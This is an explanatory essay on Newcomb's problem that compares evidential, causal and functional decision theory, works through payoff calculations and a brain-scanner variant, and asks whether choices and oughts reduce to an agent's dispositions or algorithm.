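# Whether choices and oughts reduce to an agent's dispositions or algorithm in Newcomb-like problems

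## Newcomb's problem and what it would mean to reduce choice and ought

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. An agent chooses between two ways of taking some money after a very reliable predictor has forecast the choice and arranged the money based on that forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) describes the "Newcombmania" that followed among philosophers.

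Philosophers have since built many similar cases, usually called Newcomb-like problems. In many of them, before the agent acts, a predictor has already responded to what the agent is like. Others have no predictor, and the agent's act is only a sign of something it doesn't cause, such as a gene or the choice of a like-minded partner. The cases with a predictor suggest two ideas. If someone can forecast a choice by examining the chooser, perhaps choosing is just a disposition being triggered or an algorithm producing its output. And if agents with a certain disposition reliably end up richer, perhaps what an agent ought to do is just whatever that disposition would produce. People often move from the first idea to the second, but they are different claims and need different arguments.

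### The boxes and the payoffs

In Nozick's version, one box holds $1,000 and a second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. A being has already predicted the choice, and the agent has enormous confidence in its predictions. The being put the million in the second box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. It left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both or would choose at random, for instance by tossing a coin. The agent knows all of this. Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in the 1969 version and that Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. Most later writers make the $1,000 box transparent, which makes the problem easier to follow without changing its structure. Taking only the second box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called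 two-boxing.

| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the two competing arguments in a reply to readers that Gardner printed in his column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). The first is that an agent who one-boxes will almost certainly get a million dollars, and an agent who two-boxes will almost certainly get a thousand, so the agent should one-box. The second is that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way two-boxing yields $1,000 more, so the agent should two-box. Decision theorists call the second argument a dominance argument, because one act beats the other in every state of the world.

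Dominance arguments sometimes go wrong. In his textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a student who lists "I will pass" and "I won't pass" as the possible states, notices that in both she would have more fun without studying, and concludes that she shouldn't study. She is mistaken because studying changes how likely she is to pass. The states in a dominance argument have to be independent of the acts, but the two main theories of rational choice disagree about whether this independence must be causal or probabilistic. In Newcomb's problem, whether the million is in the box is causally independent of what the agent now does, but not probabilistically independent, since learning that the agent one-boxes makes it far more likely that the box is full.

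### What the two theories compute

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Let A be an act, let S range over the possible states of the world, and let U(A, S) be how good the outcome is for the agent if it does A in state S. Then:

EDT: value of A = Σ P(S | A) × U(A, S)

Here P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S given A. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. One common way to write it changes only the probability:

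CDT: value of A = Σ P(S // A) × U(A, S)

The double stroke marks a different kind of supposing. Schwarz explains it with the hypothesis that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add that to what we already believe, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped Hitler from using them, because we know he never did. If we ask instead what would have happened if Germany had got them, we conclude that he would probably have used them. P(S | A) uses the first way of supposing and P(S // A) uses the second. Schwarz warns that the various formulations of CDT may not all be equivalent, but they agree about Newcomb's problem.

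Now take a predictor that is right 99% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses, and let value be proportional to money. EDT gives:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

CDT uses the probability that the box would be full if the agent one-boxed and the probability that it would be full if the agent two-boxed. Neither act can alter the contents, so both probabilities have the same value, q.

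One-boxing: q × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

For a causal decision theorist, the expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever probability q she assigns to the opaque box being full. She therefore takes both boxes whether she is nearly sure that it is full or nearly sure that it is empty.

The theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. If it is right with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 under EDT and two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. One-boxing is worth more when p × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, or p is above 0.5005. Many of Gardner's readers did this calculation and thought it settled the matter. Nozick pointed out that the threshold moves if the agent's utility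 isn't proportional to money.

EDT needs the probability of a prediction given an act, but a track record of being "right 99% of the time" may instead give the reverse, how often people did what the predictor had said they would do. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with proving that one doesn't follow from the other. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 999 people in every thousand, and 99% of each kind of forecast come true. Then about 91% of the people who two-box find the box full, because the predictor fills it for nearly everyone. EDT still favours one-boxing, but by about $89,000 rather than $979,000. The standard problem assumes that the predictor is 99% accurate for one-boxers and for two-boxers separately.

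### Why the disagreement lasts

Nozick considered a simple rule for settling the conflict: use dominance when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise use conditional probabilities, as EDT does. He rejected it because of cases like this one. A man doesn't know whether his father is S, who died young of an inherited disease, or T, who didn't have it. The gene for the disease also produces a leaning toward academic life. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because that would be evidence that T is his father. Nozick thought this "perfectly wild", since nothing the man does now can change who his father was. If conditional probabilities mislead here, one-boxers need to explain why the same doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem. But Nozick allowed that whatever makes one case clear and the other puzzling might also be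 a reason to answer them differently.

A second argument for two-boxing involves a friend who helped fill the boxes and can signal which choice would be better. She will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice before receiving it. Schwarz draws out the odd consequence that followers of EDT should gladly pay £500 not to learn what is in the box. Once they know the contents they will two-box, and being someone who two-boxes is evidence that the box is empty.

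One-boxers answer that people who one-box get a million, people who two-box get a thousand, and the only goal is to get as much money as possible. Two-boxers usually reply that the people who left with a thousand never had a chance at the million. For comparison, suppose there are two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde", and pressing the one that matches your hair pays a million to blondes and a thousand to everyone else. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but a dark-haired person still has no reason to press it.

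In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky denies that the cases are alike. A being who paid people for having a gene would be rewarding something other than a choice, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the predicted decision, whatever reasoning leads to it. I think this is right about hair colour, which nobody arrives at by deliberating. But it doesn't answer the dominance argument, because the box's contents are as fixed as hair colour when the agent chooses. The point is a reason for one-boxing only if an act should be judged by how well people who decide that way do, which is the second of the two claims this section began with.

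Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran a large survey of the profession in 2020 and reported on it in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). According to the survey's own page, PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned toward two-boxing, 31.2% accepted or leaned toward one-boxing, and 30.8% gave some other answer. (The figures total slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) Another 714 people skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. Decision theorists favor two-boxing more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same data, reports that 73% of them two-box and 21% one-box. That group includes only 48 people, and the data don't show whether studying decision theory makes people two-box or two-boxers are more likely to study it.

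One-boxing used to look like the natural answer outside philosophy. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing. More recent experiments suggest that this preference is not robust. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two. In the first, 84 of 99 participants (84.8%) one-boxed, while in the second, 61 of 92 (66.3%) two-boxed. The second experiment used a story stating that the predicting machine gathers its information before the show, added comprehension questions about outcomes where the machine is wrong, and drew participants from a different recruitment site. We can't tell which of these changes explains the different result. About 70% of recruits in each experiment also failed the checks and were excluded from the results. The paper suggests that people tacitly treat a very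 strong correlation as a causal link, and stop when they are made to think about the predictor's mistakes. If so, a good deal of lay one-boxing comes from misreading the case and gives EDT little support.

### The two reductions

A disposition is a standing state of an agent that makes it act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Someone can be disposed to one-box without ever meeting a predictor, just as sugar is soluble even when dry. An algorithm is the abstract procedure that an agent's physical workings carry out to turn information into an act. Two people can share the disposition to one-box but run different algorithms, if one calculates expected value from conditional probabilities and the other copies what rich people seem to do.

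The "ought" here is the ought of instrumental rationality, meaning what an agent should do given its beliefs and its aims, whatever they are. It isn't a moral ought. Isaac Asimov wrote to Gardner that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as a gesture of defiance on behalf of free will, even at the cost of a million dollars. That may be perfectly rational for him, but he has changed the problem, which stipulates that the agent cares only about the money.

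The reduction of choice is the claim that an agent's choosing an act is nothing more than its disposition being triggered or its algorithm giving that output. This is a claim about what a choice consists in, and it goes beyond the claim that choices are predictable. It also differs from determinism, since someone could hold it while thinking that brains are partly random. Predictability does make the reduction tempting, especially if the predictor measures the state of our brains first, as Nozick allowed us to imagine. Nozick noted that predictability doesn't logically imply determinism, because an uncaused decision might cause the earlier prediction if backward causation is possible. Determinism doesn't imply predictability either, since the laws that fix events might not be ones anyone could compute with.

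The reduction of ought is the claim that an agent ought to take whichever action the best disposition or algorithm for it to have would produce. In Newcomb's problem, the best disposition to have when the predictor makes its prediction is the disposition to one-box. So if the reduction is true, the agent ought to one-box.

A person can accept the reduction of choice and reject the reduction of ought. For example, a causal decision theorist might think people are entirely physical systems. She agrees that her choosing is her brain's algorithm giving an output, and that the predictor read that algorithm yesterday. But she thinks she ought to give the output with the best effects from now on, which is two-boxing, by $1,000.

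She can also use her own theory to agree about which disposition is best. Suppose that, a day before the prediction, she can take a pill that gives her a fixed disposition to one-box. The predictor will respond to the pill's effect, so taking it causes the million to be there with probability 0.99. By the CDT formula, taking the pill is worth $990,000 and remaining disposed to two-box is worth $11,000, the same figures EDT assigned to the two acts. She should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the pill. If nobody offers her one, she should take both boxes.

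James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, takes this line in a dialogue that *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* summarizes. His causal decision theorist agrees that it would have been better for her to be the one-boxing type, but denies that this gives her any reason to one-box now. She would be glad to learn that she had one-boxed, because it would indicate that she had won a million dollars, but she would still think it was the wrong choice. Ordinary two-boxers don't seem to think this way. In the paper's second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had two-boxed. This is evidence that most people don't reason with Joyce's distinction, but not that the distinction is incoherent.

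Reducing choices to dispositions does not by itself reduce what an agent ought to choose to what dispositions it ought to have. One might argue that it does, because if an act is just a disposition being triggered, there is only the disposition to assess, and that assessment must also apply to the act. But an event can consist in the triggering of a disposition and still have effects of its own. When a fire alarm's glass panel breaks, the breaking is only its fragility being triggered, yet whether it was good for the panel to break this morning is a separate question from whether it is good for such panels to be fragile. The second reduction needs the further premise that the disposition sets the standard for the act, which causal decision theorists deny.

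Conversely, someone could reduce ought without reducing choice. She could believe that free will is more than any disposition, yet hold that she ought to use it to do what the best disposition would have produced. Rule consequentialism, a moral theory with a similar structure, holds that the right act is the one that conforms to the rules with the best consequences, whatever the act's own consequences are. The theory does not depend on any particular account of what choice is.

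### Acts, dispositions, policies and procedures

In this debate, a standard of rationality can apply to acts, dispositions, policies, or decision procedures. A decision procedure is the method by which an agent makes up its mind. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In the standard problem the agent sees nothing that bears on the opaque box's contents, so its policy consists of a single act. If the box had a glass front, the agent could see it full or empty, and a policy would have to specify an act for each case.

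CDT and EDT, as philosophers usually present them, assess acts directly. It is less clear what functional decision theory (FDT) assesses. Under FDT, an agent picks the output that would have the best results wherever its algorithm is computed. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) complains that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed FDT, leave it unclear whether the theory is meant to assess acts, agents, decision procedures or their outputs. FDT's defenders often argue for it by pointing to how much money agents who follow it make. MacAskill objects that this argument supports a decision procedure, and so doesn't compete with a theory about which acts are right.

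Chess illustrates MacAskill's distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb about openings and the worth of a rook. These rules don't change what counts as winning, and we judge them by how often they lead to it. Similarly, CDT can be the correct standard for acts even if nobody should go around calculating causal expected values, and MacAskill is glad that he doesn't. So if people who consult CDT did badly, that alone wouldn't refute it as a standard.

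The distinction also creates a problem for the reduction of ought, which relies on the idea of "the best disposition", because which disposition is best depends on the agent's surroundings. MacAskill points out that in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, one would want one's child to adopt any other theory. Whether a disposition to one-box makes or loses money likewise depends on whether predictors reward or punish it. Defenders of FDT reply that only "fair" problems should count, roughly those where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on which theory it holds, though they admit they can't yet define the class precisely. Updateless decision theory (UDT), on which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it took its present observations into account, defines "best" more clearly, as having the highest expected value by the agent's own earlier probabilities.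 This definition leaves open why an agent who now knows more should still be bound by that policy.

MacAskill's own proposal is to assess everything by the same causal standard. The right act, disposition or character is the one that maximizes expected value. In Newcomb's problem, this makes two-boxing the rational act and being a one-boxer the rational disposition. He doesn't regard this as a paradox, because the irrational act of one-boxing and the rational disposition that produces it are different things. Someone who accepts the reduction of ought has to deny that a rational disposition can produce an irrational act.

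Some of Gardner's readers said that if the predictor was going to make its forecast after they had begun thinking about the problem, they would do their best to decide on one box while it was watching. A few added that they hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both boxes. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor, since one that good would have foreseen the change of mind as well.

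## Newcomb's problem with a brain scanner: what counts as the choice

In 2009 Anna Salamon built a series of posts around a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor scans the chooser's brain. A being carrying a device marked "brain scanner" flies past a man called Joe, drops the two boxes of Newcomb's problem on the ground and leaves. A trustworthy passerby explains the rules to Joe, who wants as much money as he can get. Should he take one box or two?

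People often translate "Joe should one-box" as "Joe would get more money if he one-boxed". Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start their account of CDT from the similar idea that a rational person asks what would happen if she performed each act she is considering. But Joe is a physical system, and Salamon assumes he is a deterministic one. His present state, along with whatever else reaches him before he acts, determines what he will do, so the same Joe with exactly the same past could not act differently.

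Suppose Joe is about to two-box. Then "if Joe one-boxed" describes something that, given the past, can't happen. To work out what he would get, we have to imagine changing the world so that he one-boxes, and the answer depends on how much we change. We could wait until the being has gone, then change only what Joe's hands do. The prediction stays the same, so he ends up $1,000 poorer than if we hadn't interfered. Or we could change Joe's brain before the scan. The scanner then detects a one-boxer, and Joe gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. According to Salamon, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about which of these changes "should" refers to.

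Dropping determinism doesn't help much. If Joe's brain had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misfiring and making him take one box, he could do so with exactly the same past. That would make it physically possible for only his hand movements to change, but it gives us no reason to think this is the change to imagine when we ask what he should do.

### Agents that compare what they could do

Salamon calls an agent that deliberates in the usual way a could/would/should algorithm. It has a list of acts that it labels as ones it "could" take. It gives each act a number U(a), which estimates the payoff it "would" get by taking act a, and then takes the act with the highest number, which is the one it "should" take. Followers of CDT and EDT both fit this definition, since the theories differ only in how they calculate U. Rivers and thermostats don't fit it, although they reliably bring about certain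 results. The definition doesn't restrict where the list and the numbers come from, so a program that got its numbers by rolling dice would qualify.

Salamon raises four puzzles about these algorithms:

1. They are common. People, some other animals, chess programs and scheduling software all work roughly this way, so it is presumably useful, but it isn't obvious why.
2. The natural explanation is that an agent faces several real options and does better by thinking hard about which to pick. But a deterministic agent only ever goes through one sequence of physical events, some of which we describe as "examining alternatives". It is unclear why such a system should do better than a table of stimuli and responses, or some other jumble of wires.
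3. The numbers can't be arbitrary. When a chess player estimates what would happen if she moved her queen, her estimate has some property that makes it worth having and that a dice roll lacks. It is hard to say in general what that property is.
4. All but one of the numbers concern acts that the agent won't take. Joe needs a way of supposing that he one-boxes that doesn't simply lead him to conclude that the laws of physics would have failed.

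Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, the third post of the series, illustrates the fourth puzzle with an example from Nelson Goodman. Yesterday someone ate a piece of butter that had never been heated. We want to say that the butter would have melted if heated to 150°F. But in elementary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so "if heated to 150°F, it would not have melted" is also true. "Would" must therefore have a meaning that makes one of these statements true and the other false.

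Joe doesn't yet know what he will do, so neither option is impossible from his point of view, and he can consider each without contradicting himself. (It is harder to say what "could" means for a program that can read its own code.) But he may still not know what to hold fixed when he supposes that he one-boxes. The rules of chess specify how each legal move changes the board, but no comparable rule determines whether Joe should change his opinion about what is in the opaque box.

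### Interventions on a causal graph

Salamon approaches the fourth puzzle with causal graphs, in the form developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to their direct effects. Each variable has a set of probabilities that depend only on its direct causes. In Salamon's example, the season affects whether it is sunny, and sunshine and the day of the week both affect how many people go to the beach.

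An intervention sets one variable by hand. Suppose we want to know whether more people would have gone to the beach last Wednesday if it had been sunny. We start with the graph and its ordinary probabilities, set the weather to "sunny", and ignore the arrow into it from the season. Then we compute how many people go to the beach, with the day still set to Wednesday. Setting the weather by hand gives us no evidence about the season, whereas learning that it was sunny would be a reason to think it was summer.

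For Joe, let B be the state of his brain when the being scans it, M the contents of the opaque box, and A his act. His brain affects the contents by way of the scan, and it also affects what he does. So the graph has one arrow from B to M and another from B to A, and the probabilities multiply like this:

P(B, M, A) = P(B) × P(M | B) × P(A | B)

If someone tells us that Joe one-boxed, we should revise our opinion of his brain and therefore of the box. If we set A by hand, the last factor drops out:

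P(B, M | do(A)) = P(B) × P(M | B)

Here "do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention. The probability that the box is full is now the same whichever act we set.

### Three places for the choice

The method doesn't tell Joe which variable to set, and Salamon describes three kinds of agent that set different ones.

An agent of the first kind sets its own action. According to the equation above, that action doesn't affect whether the box is full, so the agent takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000. Salamon regards this agent as simply a causal decision theorist.

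Another kind of agent sets its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its acts. The scan comes after the innards in the graph, so changing them changes both the act and the contents of the box. The agent faces the same comparison as with the pill that fixes a disposition to one-box, so it chooses one-boxing innards and one-boxes.

The last kind of agent sets the output of an abstract computation that its brain carries out. If the being predicts Joe by simulating him, the same computation produces both Joe's act and the being's forecast. Setting the output to "one-box" changes both, so this agent one-boxes too. Salamon credits the idea to Yudkowsky, who called it timeless decision theory. FDT is a later, similar theory.

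| What the agent sets | What changes along with it | Verdict for Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Its action | Only the effects of the action | Two-box |
| Its innards | The action, the scan and the contents of the box | One-box |
| The output of its algorithm | The action and every accurate simulation of the agent | One-box |

Here, treating the choice as setting the agent's internal workings leads to the same act as treating it as setting the output of the agent's computation. The two lead to different acts when another agent runs the same computation but has never scanned anyone, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

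Each of these agents ignores the causes of whatever it sets. In the comments under her post, Salamon points out that an agent which sets its innards must therefore treat them as uncorrelated with everything except their effects. Suppose the being reads Joe's genes instead of his brain, and the genes partly determine how his brain develops. If Joe sets his innards, he ignores the genes' influence on his brain, so he treats the prediction as fixed and two-boxes. He misses the million that the same reasoning would have won him if the being had scanned his brain.

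Another commenter imagines a predictor who looks only at a dot on each person's forehead. A red dot is a perfect sign of a mental dysfunction that makes people answer "one box" to every question, while people with blue dots have working brains and have always two-boxed. The commenter thinks all three agents should two-box. That is right if the dot comes from something earlier than the circuitry the agent sets, such as an accident before birth that also damaged the brain. But if the dysfunctional circuitry itself produces the red dot, an agent that sets its own circuitry would prefer the dysfunction, because it comes with a million dollars. The answer depends on how the predictor gets its information, which the standard problem leaves open.

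The abstract computation is also strange to put in a causal graph, because it has no location and exerts no force. One reader compared it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. The same discussion includes a proposal to leave the computation out and relate the physical processes in the two heads directly to each other.

These agents correspond only loosely to views about what choosing is. Someone who thinks that choosing is a disposition being triggered may want to set the innards, and someone who thinks it is an algorithm giving its output may want to set the output. But even if Joe's one-boxing consists entirely in the operation of his circuitry, we can still ask what follows if his act changes and the earlier scan doesn't. An account of what an act is made of doesn't determine which parts of the world to change when we suppose a different act.

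### Whether choosing is intervening

In 1994 Meek and Glymour suggested that CDT and EDT use the same formula for expected value and differ only over whether an agent's act counts as an intervention. Schwarz gives three reasons to doubt this in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*.

Interventions in the technical sense may not be available, because they require a cause of the act that is independent of its other causes. In a drug trial, the experimenters' payment is such a cause, because it gets people to take the drug whether or not they care about their health. If Joe's brain completely determines his act, there is no such cause, but he still has a decision to make. Robots also face decisions, and almost nobody thinks they have a will independent of their circuits.

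Even when Joe's action has a cause independent of the scan, that cause may be the wrong thing to consider. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in his muscles sometimes make him take one box. They are independent of the scan, so they qualify as interventions. But Joe doesn't control them, and they don't depend on what he wants or believes. It would be odd for him to evaluate one-boxing by supposing that these fluctuations move his arm.

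The remaining reason comes from Stern and involves an agent who gives probability 0.5 to each of two causal hypotheses. An intervention and a good outcome each have probability 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second, and they are independent on both. But supposing that the intervention occurs raises her confidence in the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and so raises the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. She would then choose the intervention because it is evidence of the good outcome, which CDT forbids.

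The remedy is to compute expected value separately under each causal hypothesis K and then average the results, using the agent's present confidence in each:

Value of A = Σ P(K) × (expected value of A given K)

Schwarz points out that this makes interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under both, so it is worth $1,000 more on average. CDT therefore doesn't need to assume that Joe's act is independent of his brain state. But it does need the formula to weight each hypothesis K by P(K), where EDT would use P(K | A), and a one-boxer will ask why his act shouldn't count as evidence about K.

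### A scanner that reads dispositions

Suppose that the scanner reads each person's disposition perfectly and that people act on their dispositions 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time they do the opposite, for reasons unrelated to the scan. The being fills the opaque box for everyone disposed to one-box and leaves it empty for everyone else.

| Disposition | If the agent one-boxes | If the agent two-boxes | Expected winnings |
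|---|---|---|---|
| To one-box | $1,000,000 (95%) | $1,001,000 (5%) | $1,000,050 |
| To two-box | $0 (5%) | $1,000 (95%) | $950 |

The disposition to one-box is worth $999,100 more than the disposition to two-box. Anyone who could choose her disposition before the scan should therefore choose to be a one-boxer, and CDT implies this too. But within each row of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The people who receive the most money have the one-boxing disposition but two-box anyway, and these occasional lapses raise the value of that disposition to $1,000,050.

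EDT's recommendation depends on what the agent knows. Say she starts out thinking the two dispositions are equally likely. The probability that she has the one-boxing disposition and the box is full is 95% given that she one-boxes, and 5% given that she two-boxes.

One-boxing: 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000

Two-boxing: 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

So according to EDT, she should one-box. Now suppose she learns that she has the one-boxing disposition. The box is then certain to be full, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. If she learns instead that she has the two-boxing disposition, the figures are $0 and $1,000. Once she knows her disposition, her act gives her no further information about the contents of the box (the disposition "screens off" the act from the contents). Either way, EDT now recommends two-boxing for the extra $1,000, which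 is the causal decision theorist's reason for two-boxing even before learning the disposition.

She has to be extremely sure of her disposition before this happens. If she is 99% confident that she has the one-boxing disposition, one-boxing is still worth about $159,000 more than two-boxing under EDT, because two-boxing would make her much less confident that she has it. The verdict changes only when her confidence in either disposition passes about 99.995%. Some defenders of EDT argue that agents can usually detect such causes in themselves, which is known as the tickle defence. It matters most in the smoking lesion case.

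If an EDT follower always learns her disposition before acting, she always two-boxes, so she can't also act on a one-boxing disposition 95% of the time. A predictor who foresaw that she would get this news and how she would react would classify her as a two-boxer and leave the box empty. The example works if "disposed to one-box" describes what people do when they don't know their disposition, and if the news comes as a surprise or reaches very few of them.

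*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short play in which a professor who follows EDT tries to avoid learning what a predictor did. Last week, a device on the ceiling scanned brains to predict whether she would give her visitor an electric shock today. It did nothing to the visitor if it predicted a shock, and gave her twenty equally painful shocks if it predicted none. The professor gets ready to shock the visitor for the visitor's own good, since visitors who are shocked today almost certainly avoided the twenty last week. When the visitor tries to tell her what happened, the professor puts her fingers in her ears. She reasons like the follower of EDT who would pay not to learn what is in the opaque box. Any news would stop her from giving the shock, and not giving it would be a sign that the visitor had already received twenty.

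The reduction of choice is most plausible if dispositions always determine acts and the errors come from the scanner. If the scanner misreads 5% of people, the one-boxing disposition is worth $950,000 and the two-boxing disposition $51,000, exactly the figures EDT gave for the two acts above. An agent who knows her disposition then also knows what she will do, and nobody with a one-boxing disposition two-boxes. In the original version, 5% of acts go against the agent's disposition, so those acts can't simply be that disposition being triggered. A reductionist could reply that the real disposition is to one-box 95% of the time, and that lapses express it too. Lapses would still pay $1,000 more than following through, so this reply defends the reduction of choice but not the reduction of ought.

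### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers can still point out that people who one-box foreseeably end up with far more money. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* takes its title from the taunt that goes with this argument, in which one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart.

Elga illustrates the taunt with an example outside the game show. A professor who accepts CDT works in a building with special electrical outlets that scan everyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, it shocks them if they do and gives them a slightly worse shock if they don't. If it predicts that they won't touch it, it never shocks them, and it plays a nice melody if they do. Cats and first-year students walk past unharmed. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet has made, so the professor keeps sticking his finger in, but he always gets shocked and has never heard the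 melody.

Lewis gives the usual reply, that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, and adds that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He takes the point from Gibbard and Harper, who conclude that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since nobody thinks the irrational act causes the reward. The professor in Elga's play could likewise say that every outcome open to him involved a shock and that he chose the milder one.

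Lewis concluded, with regret, that one-boxers could not even agree that a predictor might reward irrational people. His argument considers a predictor who announces that he will leave the million just when he foresees the choice that is irrational by EDT. EDT favours one-boxing when it makes the million more likely by over 0.001, since $1,000 is a thousandth of the prize. If one-boxing is irrational, people who one-box almost certainly get the million and people who two-box almost certainly don't, which makes one-boxing rational. If two-boxing is irrational, the same reasoning makes it rational. If the two choices are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so the choices aren't tied after all. No such predictor is therefore possible. Under EDT, expecting a large enough reward for a choice makes that choice rational, so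 irrational people can get rich only when they don't expect to.

Lewis called the result a standoff because one-boxers can consistently treat their larger winnings as proof that one-boxing is rational, and two-boxers can consistently deny this. He seems right about the argument from winnings alone, since it assumes that a choice is rational if people who make it foreseeably do best, which is close to what EDT already claims.

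In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow tries to describe a fair comparison of winnings. In his dialogue, a one-boxer called Erica and a two-boxer called Chloe face an AI bot that makes predictions from MRI scans and is right 90% of the time. Over many plays, Erica would average $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe complains that the million is there on 90% of Erica's plays but only 10% of her own. She proposes comparing both ways of choosing on the same series of boxes. Two-boxing would then average $1,000 more on either series, making $101,000 rather than $100,000 on Chloe's and $901,000 rather than $900,000 on Erica's.

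Another game raises a problem for the proposal. The bot, now right 80% of the time, puts $100 behind whichever door, black or white, it predicts the player won't choose. A player who chooses black averages $20, but white would have averaged $80 on the same series. If she chooses white, the averages are reversed. Both choices are irrational by Chloe's standard, which even Chloe finds hard to accept. She revises the standard and concludes that rational choice depends on how much wealth a person creates over the long run, not how much they end up with.

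### When a problem is fair

One-boxers can restrict the argument to fair problems, as defenders of FDT do, so they don't have to claim that every way of getting rich is rational. A fair problem pays agents according to what they do or would do, not how they decide. We can test whether a problem is fair by comparing two agents who use different theories but would act alike in every situation the problem might put them in. If the problem is fair, they can expect the same payoff.

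Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually describe it, passes the test. The predictor fills the opaque box for anyone it expects to one-box, whether she calculates conditional probabilities, ignores theory or dislikes transparent boxes. A problem that pays people for having a certain gene or hair colour fails, because two people who differ in that trait can act alike and still be paid differently.

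It is less clear whether the problem is fair when the scanner reads dispositions. Two people may both take both boxes, and one leaves with $1,001,000 because she was disposed to one-box, while the other leaves with $1,000 because she was disposed to two-box. This is unfair if fairness means paying people for what they actually do, but fair if it means paying them for what they would generally do, provided that the brain state the scanner looks for is a sign of how the person would act. A scanner that looked for traces of having read Lewis would be unfair to his readers who one-box anyway.

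A problem can also be unfair even if no one discriminates between agents. If a program's calculations give off enough heat to damage something valuable, two programs that always act alike can get different results. Salamon points out that in such a world it may be unwise to build an agent that considers alternatives.

Fairness in this sense doesn't settle the argument between Erica and Chloe, because a predictor that doesn't punish people for holding a theory can still leave them with different amounts in their boxes. Gallow describes an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent, and the left one held a million only for players whom the bot expected to take that box alone. One player, Fred, saw his million and left the other $1,000 behind. This game is fair by the test above, since it pays for what people would do, and Fred ended up much richer than Erica, who found her left box empty.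 Followers of UDT would say that Fred was right, but Erica agrees with Chloe that he made a mistake. She says that she and Fred knew different things and so faced different choices, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one.

### What could settle which change to imagine

Under Salamon's translation of "should", two-boxers and one-boxers imagine different changes, and one might object that nothing makes either change the right one. English doesn't decide between them. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at 8am. He can truly say that if he had got up at 6am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm. Philosophers call this a backtracking reading, because it changes the past to fit the supposition. Lewis sets such readings aside when he says that he would be $1,000 poorer if he took one box. The paper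 allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a meaning that rules them out. But a stipulation only settles what a sentence means, and a one-boxer can accept it and still ask why a rational person should care about that sentence. Dorst makes the related argument that people who define CDT by counterfactuals must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or give up the definition.

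There are better reasons than English usage for restricting the change. In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz considers someone who is afraid of heights and sensibly stays away from the edge of a cliff. If she had gone to the edge, the natural explanation would be that she wasn't afraid. Standing at the edge without fear might well be better than staying back in fear. So if we change her motives to fit the act, we get the result that she should have gone. This is absurd, because she is afraid and deciding to go wouldn't have removed her fear.

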